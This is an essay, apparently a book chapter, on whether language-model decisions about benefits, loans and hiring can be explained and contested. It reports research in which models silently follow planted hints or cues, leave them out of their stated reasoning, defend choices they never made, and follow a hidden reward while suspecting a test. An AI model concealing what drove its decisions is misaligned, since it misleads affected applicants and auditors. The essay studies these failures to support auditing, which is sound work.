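*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness in machine learning, uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision. In the first, the decision-maker applies its criteria inconsistently. In the second, it applies them consistently but has no good reason for using them, as when a coach picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Ana's refusal is of the first kind. According to the chapter, inconsistency is objectionable because it treats similar people differently without justification and makes it hard for them to plan their lives.

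This objection is strongest against public bodies. The law often requires governments to have a rational basis for their decisions, partly because the people affected can't go to a competitor. The chapter notes, citing Creel and Hellman, that private firms are often free to make poorly reasoned decisions.

It is also harder to say how a firm's arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. A lender that turns away good borrowers at random loses money, but borrowers have no obvious right to a lender that pursues profits competently. They have a better complaint if they relied on criteria the lender published, because a lender that then lets a random draw decide close cases comes near to breaking a promise. The chapter argues that firms owe people more than this. Few of us would accept an employer or lender that flipped a coin, because doing so disrespects people with so much at stake.

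Randomness can even make a group of decisions fairer. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) worry about people whom every decision-maker turns away. They report that more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring tools, so one mistaken judgement could lead many employers to reject the same candidate. Suppose five employers each ran a system that rejected a candidate on 70 per cent of independent runs. All five would reject her only 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). A perfectly repeatable system that rejected her once would reject her all five times. This doesn't help Ana much if only one agency awards the grant.

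### Declared and undeclared lotteries

Jain and colleagues argue that fairness sometimes requires chance. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who held that people can have a claim to something even when there isn't enough of it for everyone. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance, which Broome called a "surrogate satisfaction". He thought that if one patient's claim is slightly stronger, that patient should have a slightly better chance, but the other should still have some.

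In the simplest version, each person's chance of winning a given draw is the strength of her claim divided by the total strength of all remaining claims. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that this could be very unfair when claims differ greatly in strength. Jain and colleagues adapt his objection to two patients, one with a 99 per cent chance of surviving and the other with a 1 per cent chance. In response, they propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed automatically and only those near the cut-off go into a draw.

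They tested this on Swiss unemployment data, with help available for a quarter of the people. They gave half of the places to the people with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed for at least a year. They drew lots for the rest among the next group, which had twice as many people as remaining places. Accuracy, measured as the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed that long, fell by only 0.8 per cent compared with giving every place to the people with the highest predicted risk. Choosing at random reduces accuracy very little when a model can barely distinguish between people.

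In another version, Jain and colleagues retrained a model 11 times. People whom all the resulting models selected got a place, and everyone else got a chance proportional to the number of models that had selected them. This resembles Ana's outcome distribution, so a deployer might claim that its language model already runs a fair lottery in which she holds 30 of 100 tickets.

That claim would need much more evidence. Broome's lottery gives better chances to people with stronger claims, but Ana's 30 per cent doesn't measure her need or her eligibility. The argument for a lottery also assumes scarcity. If the rules promise a grant to everyone who qualifies, and Ana qualifies, a random refusal denies her something the agency owes her. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because each defendant should get a judgement on her own case, not a comparison with other people's. Asylum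 seekers seem to be owed the same kind of judgement.

Suppose, though, that the agency had only 300 grants for 1,000 equally deserving people. It could announce a draw and write to Ana: "You qualified, but we had 300 grants for 1,000 qualified applicants, and your number did not come up." The letter wouldn't explain why she lost and someone else won, but it would still be a good explanation. Some schools and medical schools have admitted students this way, and hospitals have used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments. So the lack of a reason for one outcome over the other can't by itself wrong Ana.

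An undeclared lottery with the same odds is much worse. Ana's letter would give her short work history as the reason, and she might spend months trying to improve it, or decide she was ineligible and never reapply. She couldn't ask whether the draw was fair, because she wouldn't know there had been one. In a declared lottery, someone with authority over the grant has decided that chance should play a part and can defend that choice in public. When the chance comes from a language model's default settings, perhaps nobody made that choice.

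### Are human decision-makers any better?

A common defence of generative AI is that human decisions are also inconsistent and hard to explain. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a blog post by the law firm Debevoise, makes this case in detail. It distinguishes "model explainability", an account of exactly how every factor combined to produce the output, from "rationale explainability", which names only the main factors. A loan officer can't give a full account of the first kind. She may not know how much her view of the economy influenced her, or exactly why she doubted that an applicant's side business would keep earning. US credit law requires lenders to give only the main reasons. Debevoise concludes that, for most decisions, generative AI can already be as explainable as people expect humans to be.

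The argument succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of a model's inner workings, since nobody demands this of an official. It is weaker against someone who asks only for the main reasons for a decision. Debevoise concedes that a language model's own account of its output "almost certainly won't be accurate". But Debevoise's example of an AI tool that scores CVs assumes that the tool can name the two factors that weighed most heavily. If the tool can't do this reliably, it doesn't meet the standard that Debevoise sets for humans.

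Humans are inconsistent too. Jain and colleagues cite research showing that judges often disagree about the same case, and that individual judges disagree with their own earlier decisions in similar cases. Jain and colleagues don't consider this an acceptable lottery, because social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. A language model's variation isn't guaranteed to be fair either.

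Human inconsistency can be easier to explain than a model's, even when the odds are the same. If the agency employs ten officials, of whom seven would always refuse a file like Ana's and three would always approve it, her chance of refusal is again 70 per cent. But these officials disagree for a reason, since the seven who would refuse her think six months of work is too short and the other three don't. A tribunal can decide who is right, and the agency can tell all ten to follow the ruling. When one model gives both answers to the same file under the same instructions, there may be no disagreement about the rules to settle. Real officials are less consistent than these ten, so the difference is one of degree.

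*When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the comparison with individual humans. Organisations usually make hiring, lending and benefits decisions, and they have rules, records and ways to complain partly to control the whims of individual staff. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that organisations require reasons precisely because "human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". On this view, a loan officer's inability to explain herself fully is an argument for requiring reasons from her, and it doesn't excuse a deployer from giving them.

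An applicant can also question an official, for example by telling a loan officer that her credit file contains a mistake or a caseworker that he has misapplied a rule. If the official says that six months of work is too short, Ana can show him a contract for nine months, or point to someone he approved after five months. He then has to change the decision or give a better reason, which she can also challenge. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions too, but its answer is newly generated text, and the deployer isn't committed to applying the same reason to the next applicant.

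This reply holds even if officials don't know why they decided as they did. An official may invent a respectable reason after deciding on instinct, and the chapter acknowledges that bureaucracies can be as capricious as the people in them. But once he gives the reason in the agency's name, Ana can hold the agency to it. A deployer could get some of the same benefit by having an official adopt the reasons in a letter and answer for them, provided he had checked that they justified the decision.

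Matching human consistency is also too low a standard. An agency can find out how close a language model's decision was by running the model on Ana's file 100 times. It may never learn this about an official's decision, because it can't ask the official to decide her case 100 times with no memory of the earlier attempts.

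## Can the model's own stated reasons be trusted?

The reasons a model writes for its decision are useful as claims about the case that someone can check, but they are not a reliable record of what produced the decision. In a 2026 test of 12 models, when a planted hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning left out the hint in 10 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the model. How far stated reasons can be trusted also depends on when the model wrote them.

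### Reasons written before, with and after the decision

If the model works through Ana's file before it writes "refused", that reasoning, called a chain of thought, can shape the verdict. The reasoning may still be incomplete. The model also computes the verdict from the file itself, so Ana's sentence about her sister can affect the result without appearing in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested how far models rely on their reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. The effect on the answers varied widely from task to task.

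If the model writes "refused" and then a rationale, the rationale can't have influenced the verdict, but the request for a rationale can, because it is part of the prompt. In experiments on risky choices, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the choices of an ideally rational agent, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. An agency that tested its system without rationales and later began requesting them would have to test it again.

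The deployer can also ask for an explanation afterwards, in a new run. If the model decides Ana's case again, it will approve her 30 per cent of the time, leaving no refusal to explain. The deployer can instead tell the model that the answer was "refused" and ask why, but the model will then write reasons for a refusal whether or not it would have refused her on that run. The system refuses Ben on only 30 of 100 runs, so the new run would probably have approved him, yet his letter could sound just as certain as Ana's.

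Models readily write such letters. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models made-up cases in hiring, medicine, credit and law, told them the outcome of each and asked them to justify it. Veldanda then had the same models justify the opposite outcome in each case.

A model may defend a choice it has just rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 models to choose the better of two chatbot replies and explain why, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, but the other six did so in 4 to 33 per cent. When Wu had the models first give only a label, with no explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, although six models still caught nearly every switch. Some models had apparently noticed the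 switch by comparing the claim with their earlier text, which a new run given only Ana's file and the word "refused" would not have.

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that a model's explanation of a human decision should get no credit for qualities that a system told only the outcome could reproduce. The agency could apply a similar check to its own system by giving a second model Ana's file and the refusal, then comparing the second model's letter with the original. If readers find both equally convincing, the original's persuasiveness is no evidence that it describes how the system decided.

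### When decisions and reasons vary separately

The decision and the reasons can each stay the same or change from run to run. Suppose the agency runs four versions of its system on Ana's file, 100 times each.

| Decision | Reasons | Ana's 100 runs | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 100 refusals, all citing her six months of work | The system is repeatable, but it may leave out the same influence every time |
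| Stable | Changing | 100 refusals: 45 cite her work history, 35 her savings, 20 a missing payslip | Either several grounds each justify refusal and every letter is incomplete, or some of the grounds are makeweights |
| Changing | Stable | All 100 cite her six months of work, which 70 call "too short" and 30 call "a recent, steady start" | The cited fact can't explain why one run refused her and another approved her |
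| Changing | Changing | 70 refusals cite her work history, 30 approvals cite her rent arrears | The reasons fit the decisions, but they may have produced them or merely followed them |

An auditor who looked only at decisions would pass both of the stable versions. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) shows how much such an audit can miss. Shergadwala, who works for the HR software company Workday, had models repeatedly check AI-written performance reviews and career statements against a list of instructions. Their yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99 per cent of the time. To measure how consistent their reasons were, Shergadwala grouped equivalent justifications and took the share of runs in the largest group. That share fell to about 19 per cent for instructions that required counting, such as a word limit, because the models kept reporting different counts. It ranged from 35 to 83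 per cent for judgements of tone and style, and was above 90 per cent for finding specific items in the text.

This strict measure treats word counts of 155 and 156 as different reasons, so the 19 per cent reflects arithmetic errors more than changes in the grounds for a decision. Arithmetic errors still matter in a benefits letter. If Ana's refusal gives her monthly income as £1,140 but her file adds up to £1,190, she can't tell whether the mistake affected the result. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can verify, and the agency could calculate her income and months of work that way before the model writes anything.

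### What a planted cue reveals

It is hard to prove that a model's explanation leaves out a reason, because nobody has a complete list of what influenced the model. Researchers get around this by adding an influence themselves.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) is an important early study of this question. According to Young, the researchers added misleading features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning. Veldanda reports that models in the same study also gave answers that followed a social stereotype and justified them on other grounds.

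Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so long reasoning is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

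Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 exam questions:

1. The model answers a question with four options. Suppose it picks B.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, say D. One hint cites a Stanford professor who favours D, and another tells the model that it chose D in an earlier conversation.
3. If the answer moves from B to D, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
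4. A judge, another language model, then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges that it relied on the hint.

If the stated reasoning for D is purely about chemistry, it probably leaves out what changed the answer. Young collected 10,276 changed answers and found the hint acknowledged in the reasoning for 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not reliably higher for larger models. It also varied by type of hint, from 79.4 per cent for a tip from a stolen answer key to 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent for the model's own supposed earlier answer.

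These rates are rough. A second method of judging the same reasoning gave 82.6 per cent overall, and the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

Young asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have moved to the hinted option by chance, in which case there was no influence to disclose. If this happened in 2 per cent of runs, it would produce about 120 false cases for each type of hint. That is nearly a fifth of the 650 cases for the earlier-answer hint, but under 4 per cent of the 3,232 for the stolen answer key. Chance could therefore make the lowest disclosure rate look worse than it is, but it probably wouldn't explain most of the omissions.

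The models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A cruder keyword search found some mention of it in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning and 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A claimant normally receives a letter containing something like the final answer, so a deployer that stores only the letter may discard the best available evidence of what influenced the decision.

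### Cues inside the documents

In a benefits system, an improper influence on the model is more likely to be somewhere in the case file than to be presented openly as a hint. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference affects how faithful a model's stated reasoning is. They asked 15 open-weight models for views on contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included a cue about which answer the user would prefer. The cue was either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had returned. It either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

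All 15 models recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue came from the tool or when they had to infer it. The drop when the cue came from the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a model follows a cue silently:

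silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half of the answers follow the cue and the reasoning acknowledges this in 60 per cent of them, the model follows the cue without acknowledging it in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, of all cases. Some answers will match the preference by coincidence, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates within each. The task also differs considerably from deciding a claim. Still, an agency whose system searches old correspondence has reason to worry about a caseworker's dismissive email about Ana. The model would have to infer the cue from a document returned by a tool, and these models' reasoning acknowledged cues of that kind least often.

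Both this study and Young's used open-weight models, so their rates may not carry over to the closed models that many deployers rent.

### Unmentioned influences on loans and hiring

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on models' decisions that nobody had planted. They had seven models make hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They used another model to generate a list of application features that might affect the decisions, then produced two versions of each application that differed in one feature. They reported a feature if it reliably shifted decisions but appeared in the reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

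Researchers found many influences on decisions that the models' stated reasons left out. In hiring, five of the seven models slightly favoured women without giving sex as a reason. Two models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it rejected one applicant and approved the other. The stated reason for the rejection was the ratio of debt to income, and the stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Both reasons were consistent with the file, so checking either decision letter against it would find no error.

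Religion appeared as a stated reason in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, so some of those flips were probably ordinary variation. Their significance figure implies that decisions flipped on roughly 350 of 2,500 pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance flips decisions equally in both directions, religion caused only about 90 of them. But if religion had appeared in the stated reasons for all 90, it would have appeared in about a quarter of the flipped cases, twice the actual rate.

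Reasons may be least reliable in the close cases where decisions vary most. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured whether each step in a chain of thought depends on the earlier steps that appear to support it. Suppose step five concludes that Ana can pay her rent, and the text derives this from her income in step two. If the model's prediction of step five also depends on a remark about her sister in step three, that dependence is hidden. Their score for unfaithfulness is

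D₁ / D

where D is all the information that earlier steps provide about later ones, and D₁ is the part that comes from steps outside the apparent support. In mathematics problems and questions that combine several facts, the score for the final answer was higher when the model was less certain of that answer. It had no consistent relation to whether the answer was right. Wu found something similar, since models accepted a false account of their choice more often when their original preference was weak. Neither study tested decisions about people, but both give reason to be more suspicious of the reasons for Ana's 70 per cent refusal than of those for a 99.9 per cent one.

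### Do the reasons match the file?

It is easier to test whether the reasons agree with the documents, the rules and the decision than to test whether they are faithful. In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb applied the easier test to four open-weight models that screened CVs for 14 jobs. Part of the audit examined attempts to push the model towards a decision, either by staff without the authority to change the rules or through text inside a CV. Roy and colleagues compared the model's assessment with and without the attempt in 2,191 cases where the original decision went against the one being pushed for.

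In 2,098 of these the decision didn't change, and only eight (0.4 per cent) had new problems in the justification. An employer that checked only decisions would have missed those eight, where the stated reasons no longer matched the CV or the rules. In the other 93 the decision reversed, and all 93 had a new problem.

The eight cases show that a model's stated reasons can change while its decision stays the same, but they also suggest that this was rare here. The 93 out of 93 result is less striking than it looks. The CV and the employer's rules hadn't changed, so a justification almost had to misstate one of them or contradict the new decision. The audit didn't measure how reasons vary when nobody interferes, and Roy and colleagues say it can't show whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation.

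In another test, which may matter more to an ordinary applicant, they removed the evidence for three required qualifications from each CV and asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87 per cent of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26 per cent. With some models, a statement such as "the candidate has the required SQL experience" therefore needs checking, though it is easy to read and verify.

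### Do some groups get worse explanations?

Even if two people get the same decision, one may get a fuller explanation. Veldanda's study tested this with 80 invented cases, changing only a name or other detail that signalled sex, race, age or religion. The paired explanations differed significantly, in the statistical sense, on all eight measures used, which included length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging and reading level. The average difference in length within a pair was 30 words overall and 74 words for Qwen3 32B, the model with the largest gap.

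That result is weak evidence for or against unfair treatment. The test used the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so a pair counted the same whichever person got the longer explanation. Two explanations of the same case would usually differ somewhat even with the same name on both, and the study reports no repeat runs with the same name for comparison.

The directional results are weaker. Of 25 comparisons between groups, four reached the 5 per cent significance level, where chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave slightly more reasons. Explanations for people with Muslim names gave about one and a half fewer reasons than those for people with Christian names, but that result comes from only eight cases put to five models. None of the listed differences by race was significant.

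The result for Muslims is worth testing on a larger scale, because people who receive fewer reasons have fewer to challenge. Deployers also shouldn't count on a simple instruction to fix such differences. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally fully to everyone, had no significant effect on the length, tone, hedging or reading level of their explanations.

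### Adopting the reasons

The best defence of stated reasons is that people can check them, whether or not they are faithful. Ana can read "you have worked for six months and the scheme requires twelve" without technical help. She can compare it with her payslips and the published rules, and if it is wrong she knows what to send. Incomplete reasoning can also help auditors. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation. If the reasoning mentions a caseworker's hostile email, auditors have a strong reason to investigate whether the email affected the decision. The email may have affected the decision even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

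The agency can go further and adopt the reasons as its own. An official checks that Ana has worked for six months, that the scheme requires twelve, and that falling short is enough for a refusal. If all three are true, he signs the letter, and the agency answers for it. It then matters less whether the model was really reacting to her phrasing, because the agency has a valid ground that it is prepared to defend.

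Adopting the model's stated reason affects cases beyond Ana's. If twelve months of work is a strict requirement, the system's 30 approvals were mistakes, and the agency can't keep approving other people with six months. Unless the agency commits to applying the requirement to everyone, the signature adds little except a name.

Having an official sign the model's letter works less well when the rules require judgement, such as whether an applicant has made "reasonable efforts" to find work, because the official might sign whichever letter he was given. The agency could test this by showing officials a refusal and an approval written from the same file, without telling them which one came from the run that counted. If an official would sign either, the outcome still depends on chance.

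Checking letters one at a time also can't uncover an influence like the one Arcuschin and colleagues found. The debt ratio was correct in both of those loan decisions, and the preference for minority religions appeared only across thousands of applications. An official's sincere agreement isn't conclusive either. When Wu also ran the switched-choice experiment on 50 people, they missed 91 per cent of the switches, and many justified the reply they had rejected.

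Timing also matters in law, because EU law requires deployers to explain what they "actually applied", and US credit rules require lenders to explain what they "actually considered". An official who weighs the work history before the agency issues the decision can truthfully give it as a reason. If he weighs it only after Ana complains, his judgement played no part in the refusal.

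## Can the reasons be found by testing or inspecting the model?

Testing can show which facts in Ana's file make a refusal more likely, and inspecting the model can sometimes reveal an influence that its written reasons leave out. Neither method can explain why the run used to decide her case ended in refusal when 30 others ended in approval, or show by itself that the refusal was wrong.

### Dividing the decision among the facts

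Feature attribution methods give each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The two best known, LIME and SHAP, do this without examining the model's internals. They hide parts of the input, run the model on what is left and record how the output changes. In a written application, the parts can be words, sentences or whole documents.

Suppose the agency tests two facts, Ana's six months of work and her savings, and these are the true refusal rates for the four versions of her file:

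| Version of the file | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 20% |
| Work history only | 30% |
| Savings only | 40% |
| Both (her actual file) | 70% |

SHAP scores a fact by averaging its effect over every order in which the facts could be added. Adding the work history first raises the refusal rate from 20 to 30 per cent, while adding it after the savings raises the rate from 40 to 70 per cent. Its score is the average of these 10- and 30-point increases, which is 20 points. The savings score 30 points by the same method. The two scores add up to 50 points, the difference in refusal rate between the file with neither fact and the file with both.

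LIME fits a simple formula to the results instead. As Freiesleben and colleagues define it, the formula adds up the features, each multiplied by its own weight, and approximates the model only for inputs close to the one in question. If all four versions count equally, the best fit is:

refusal rate = 15 + 20 × (work history present) + 30 × (savings present)

For Ana's full file this gives 65 per cent, not 70, because a sum leaves out the extra effect the two facts have together. LIME normally gives the most weight to the versions closest to the original, which would move the score for her work history from 20 towards 30.

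Her work history therefore adds 10, 20 or 30 points, depending on what it is compared with. Without her short work history, her refusal rate would fall by 30 points, but Ana would probably read a score of 20 as meaning that it would fall by 20.

Text causes problems that a form with numbered boxes doesn't. If the software hides single words, it may turn "I have not missed a rent payment" into "I have missed a rent payment" and measure the effect of a statement the person never made. If it hides whole sentences, the results don't show which phrase mattered. The model may also treat a gap as missing evidence and refuse for that reason. Freiesleben and colleagues raise a related objection to counterfactual Shapley values, a variant of SHAP that relies heavily on the model's output for cases far from the person's own.

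Randomness also makes the scores less precise. If the model answers in one word and the provider discloses the probabilities, the agency can read the four refusal rates almost exactly. Otherwise it has to estimate them from repeated runs. With 100 runs of each version, the score for Ana's work history would be 20 points, with a 95 per cent margin of about 9 points either way, and the score for her savings would be 30 points, with the same margin. Work history would score higher than savings in about 7 per cent of such analyses, or about a quarter of them with only 20 runs of each version. If the agency repeated the analysis, the first and second "main factors" listed in its letter could therefore change places.

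The number of versions also doubles with each extra fact. Ten facts give 1,024 versions, or 102,400 runs if each is tested 100 times, so practical tools test only a random selection. Two analyses can therefore disagree even when the model is perfectly repeatable, unless the software fixes its random seed.

### Changing one fact and running the file again

A repeated counterfactual test asks a narrower question and gives an answer that is easier to understand:

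1. The agency picks one fact and writes a second version of the file without it, or with a different value.
2. It runs both versions many times on the same model with the same instructions. It mixes the two versions together, so that a change at the provider affects both equally.
3. It subtracts one refusal rate from the other.
4. It works out how far the difference could be due to chance.

Suppose the agency takes out the six months of work and refusals fall from 70 in 100 runs to 40 in 100. The difference is 30 points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of runs of each version, the 95 per cent interval is:

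(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The square root of 0.0021 + 0.0024 is 0.067, so the margin is about 13 points either way. The true effect probably lies between 17 and 43 points, which is a wide range but well above zero.

Running each version once would give almost no evidence of whether the work history matters. Two runs of Ana's unchanged file disagree 42 per cent of the time, so the two versions would disagree that often even if the work history had no effect. If the effect is real, they would disagree 54 per cent of the time, only slightly more often.

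This matters for proposals to let people test the system themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* sketches a "multi-shot" approach in which the affected person can test her own changes a limited number of times, and Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend such limited access. The idea suits a conventional credit model, which returns the same answer each time. But if Ana submitted the same file five times to a system like hers, she would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.7⁵). If she had made a trivial edit before each try, she might credit the edit for the approval. To be useful to her, each try would have to return a refusal rate from many runs.

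Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. To narrow it from 13 points to 5, the agency would need about 700 runs of each version. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 3.7 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found for minority religions, it would need about 2,500 runs of each version. A test on one person's file can therefore find the main influences on the decision but will usually miss a slight bias.

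Testing many facts also produces false alarms. If ten facts have no effect and the agency tests each at the usual 95 per cent level, the chance that at least one appears to matter could be as high as 40 per cent. A stricter standard that allows for ten tests would widen the margin in Ana's case to about 19 points, and the effect of her work history would still exceed it.

The same precision can be reached with fewer runs. If the provider discloses the probabilities of a one-word verdict, one run of each version can replace the hundred. A deployer that controls the random draws can use the same draws for both versions, as Chatzi and colleagues do. This would cut the margin from 13 points to about 9, as would running roughly twice as many tests. The advantage fades when the model writes pages of reasoning before its verdict.

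More runs don't help if the changed file is a poor comparison. Removing the sentence about six months of work may leave payslips that begin in June, from which the model can infer the same thing, so the test would understate the effect. If the agency removes the payslips too, it also changes the evidence of Ana's income, and it can't tell whether her income or her length of work mattered. Replacing "six months" with "thirty years" could make the file contradict Ana's age.

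Testing one fact at a time can also miss the effect of two facts together. The system might refuse another applicant 70 per cent of the time if her file contains her savings, her work history or both, and 20 per cent of the time if it contains neither. Removing either fact alone changes nothing, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters, but removing both lowers the refusal rate by 50 percentage points. SHAP handles this case better by attributing 25 points to each fact, but the agency would still be wrong to tell her that correcting only one of them would help.

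Since rewording alone can change decisions, the agency should also test an edit that changes the wording but none of the facts. If that edit lowers refusals from 70 to 55 per cent, the agency can't attribute the full 30-point drop to the work history. Writing the changed file in several ways and averaging the results would be better.

### Influence is not error

All these results describe what influenced the system. Ana may care more about whether the system was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three popular explanation methods can't establish this, even when the affected person has a correct intuition about how decisions should work and the explanation conflicts with it.

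Counterfactual explanations can conflict with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant but would have approved someone almost identical. If the intuition applies, one of those decisions is wrong, but the wrong one might be the approval. The intuition also has exceptions. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old with the same finances, since only the 18-year-old can legally take on the debt.

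With LIME, the conflict is about whether a factor raises or lowers the chance of approval. An applicant might learn that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems absurd. If a larger loan should not have helped, and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some application similar to hers. The estimate for her own application may still be right, and the error may be too small to change any decision.

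The third method, Anchors, looks for a set of facts that nearly guarantees the decision even when everything else varies, such as "less than a year in work". If those facts seem like good reasons to approve someone, the conflict can reveal a wrong decision somewhere near hers. Freiesleben and colleagues say only that all of these errors are "somewhere", and most models make some errors. They didn't analyse ordinary SHAP scores or methods that inspect the model's internals, but they expect that no explanation of this kind would be enough on its own to overturn a decision.

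Random outputs make the three methods even weaker. If a near-identical file gets the opposite result, the difference may be due only to chance, since Ana's own file gets both results. It would be hard to find any rule for her using Anchors, because even with every fact in her file held fixed, the model refuses her on only 70 per cent of runs.

What would count as evidence of error, according to Freiesleben and colleagues, is incorrect data, relevant facts that the system never considered, or disagreement between equally good models. Their argument about disagreement comes with a lower bound. If a developer picks at random among models that are equally well supported, the probability of picking one that decides a person's case wrongly is at least

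min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The argument concerns models that developers trained differently, but it also applies to repeated runs. If the rules allow only one correct answer for Ana, the system decides her case wrongly at least 30 per cent of the time, because 70 per cent of runs are wrong if she should be approved and 30 per cent are wrong if she should be refused. We can establish this without knowing which answer is correct. This is a serious criticism of the system, and a stronger one than any attribution score could support. But it concerns the procedure, so it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. Her refusal could be correct even though the system that produced it is unreliable.

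Varying outputs also make it harder to challenge a decision based on incorrect data. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a decision open to challenge if the correct data would have reversed it. Suppose the agency recorded six months of work when Ana had worked for fourteen, and correcting the figure lowers her chance of refusal from 70 to 40 per cent. The correction doesn't strictly reverse the decision, because she could have been approved or refused with either figure. But the agency's mistake halved her chance of approval, so it would be unreasonable for the agency to defend the refusal on that basis. It should decide the case again with the right figure.

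### Looking inside the model

To produce each word, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent. They need the model's files or its provider's help, because a rented model normally returns only text.

An attribution graph is a map of how parts of the input led to one particular output:

1. Researchers train a second model to break the activations into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable theme.
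2. For the chosen output, they estimate how much a small change in each active feature would have changed later features and the final word.
3. They keep the strongest links and label the features, usually by looking at the texts that activate them most.
4. They suppress or amplify a feature and check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

Relying on the labels of a model's internal features, without testing what the features do, can produce a convincing but false story. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass. Both seemed from their labels to be about green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second turned out to concern the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When researchers asked for green's code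 and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

To see how often labels mislead, the same team collected ten groups of similar-looking features, each with only one that affected the output, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank them. Using the texts that activated each feature most, it scored 0.457, where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. The score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features. These are preliminary results from a small test, but they matter for Ana's agency because a feature labelled "unstable employment" could be active in her case without having contributed to the refusal.

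Another approach translates activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of the model together. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must contain. After training, the descriptions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

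The method can find influences that the model doesn't mention. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The method's descriptions did mention it, along with a suspicion that this was a test. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and fed the difference back into the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because it shows that altering the supposed cause affects the answer.

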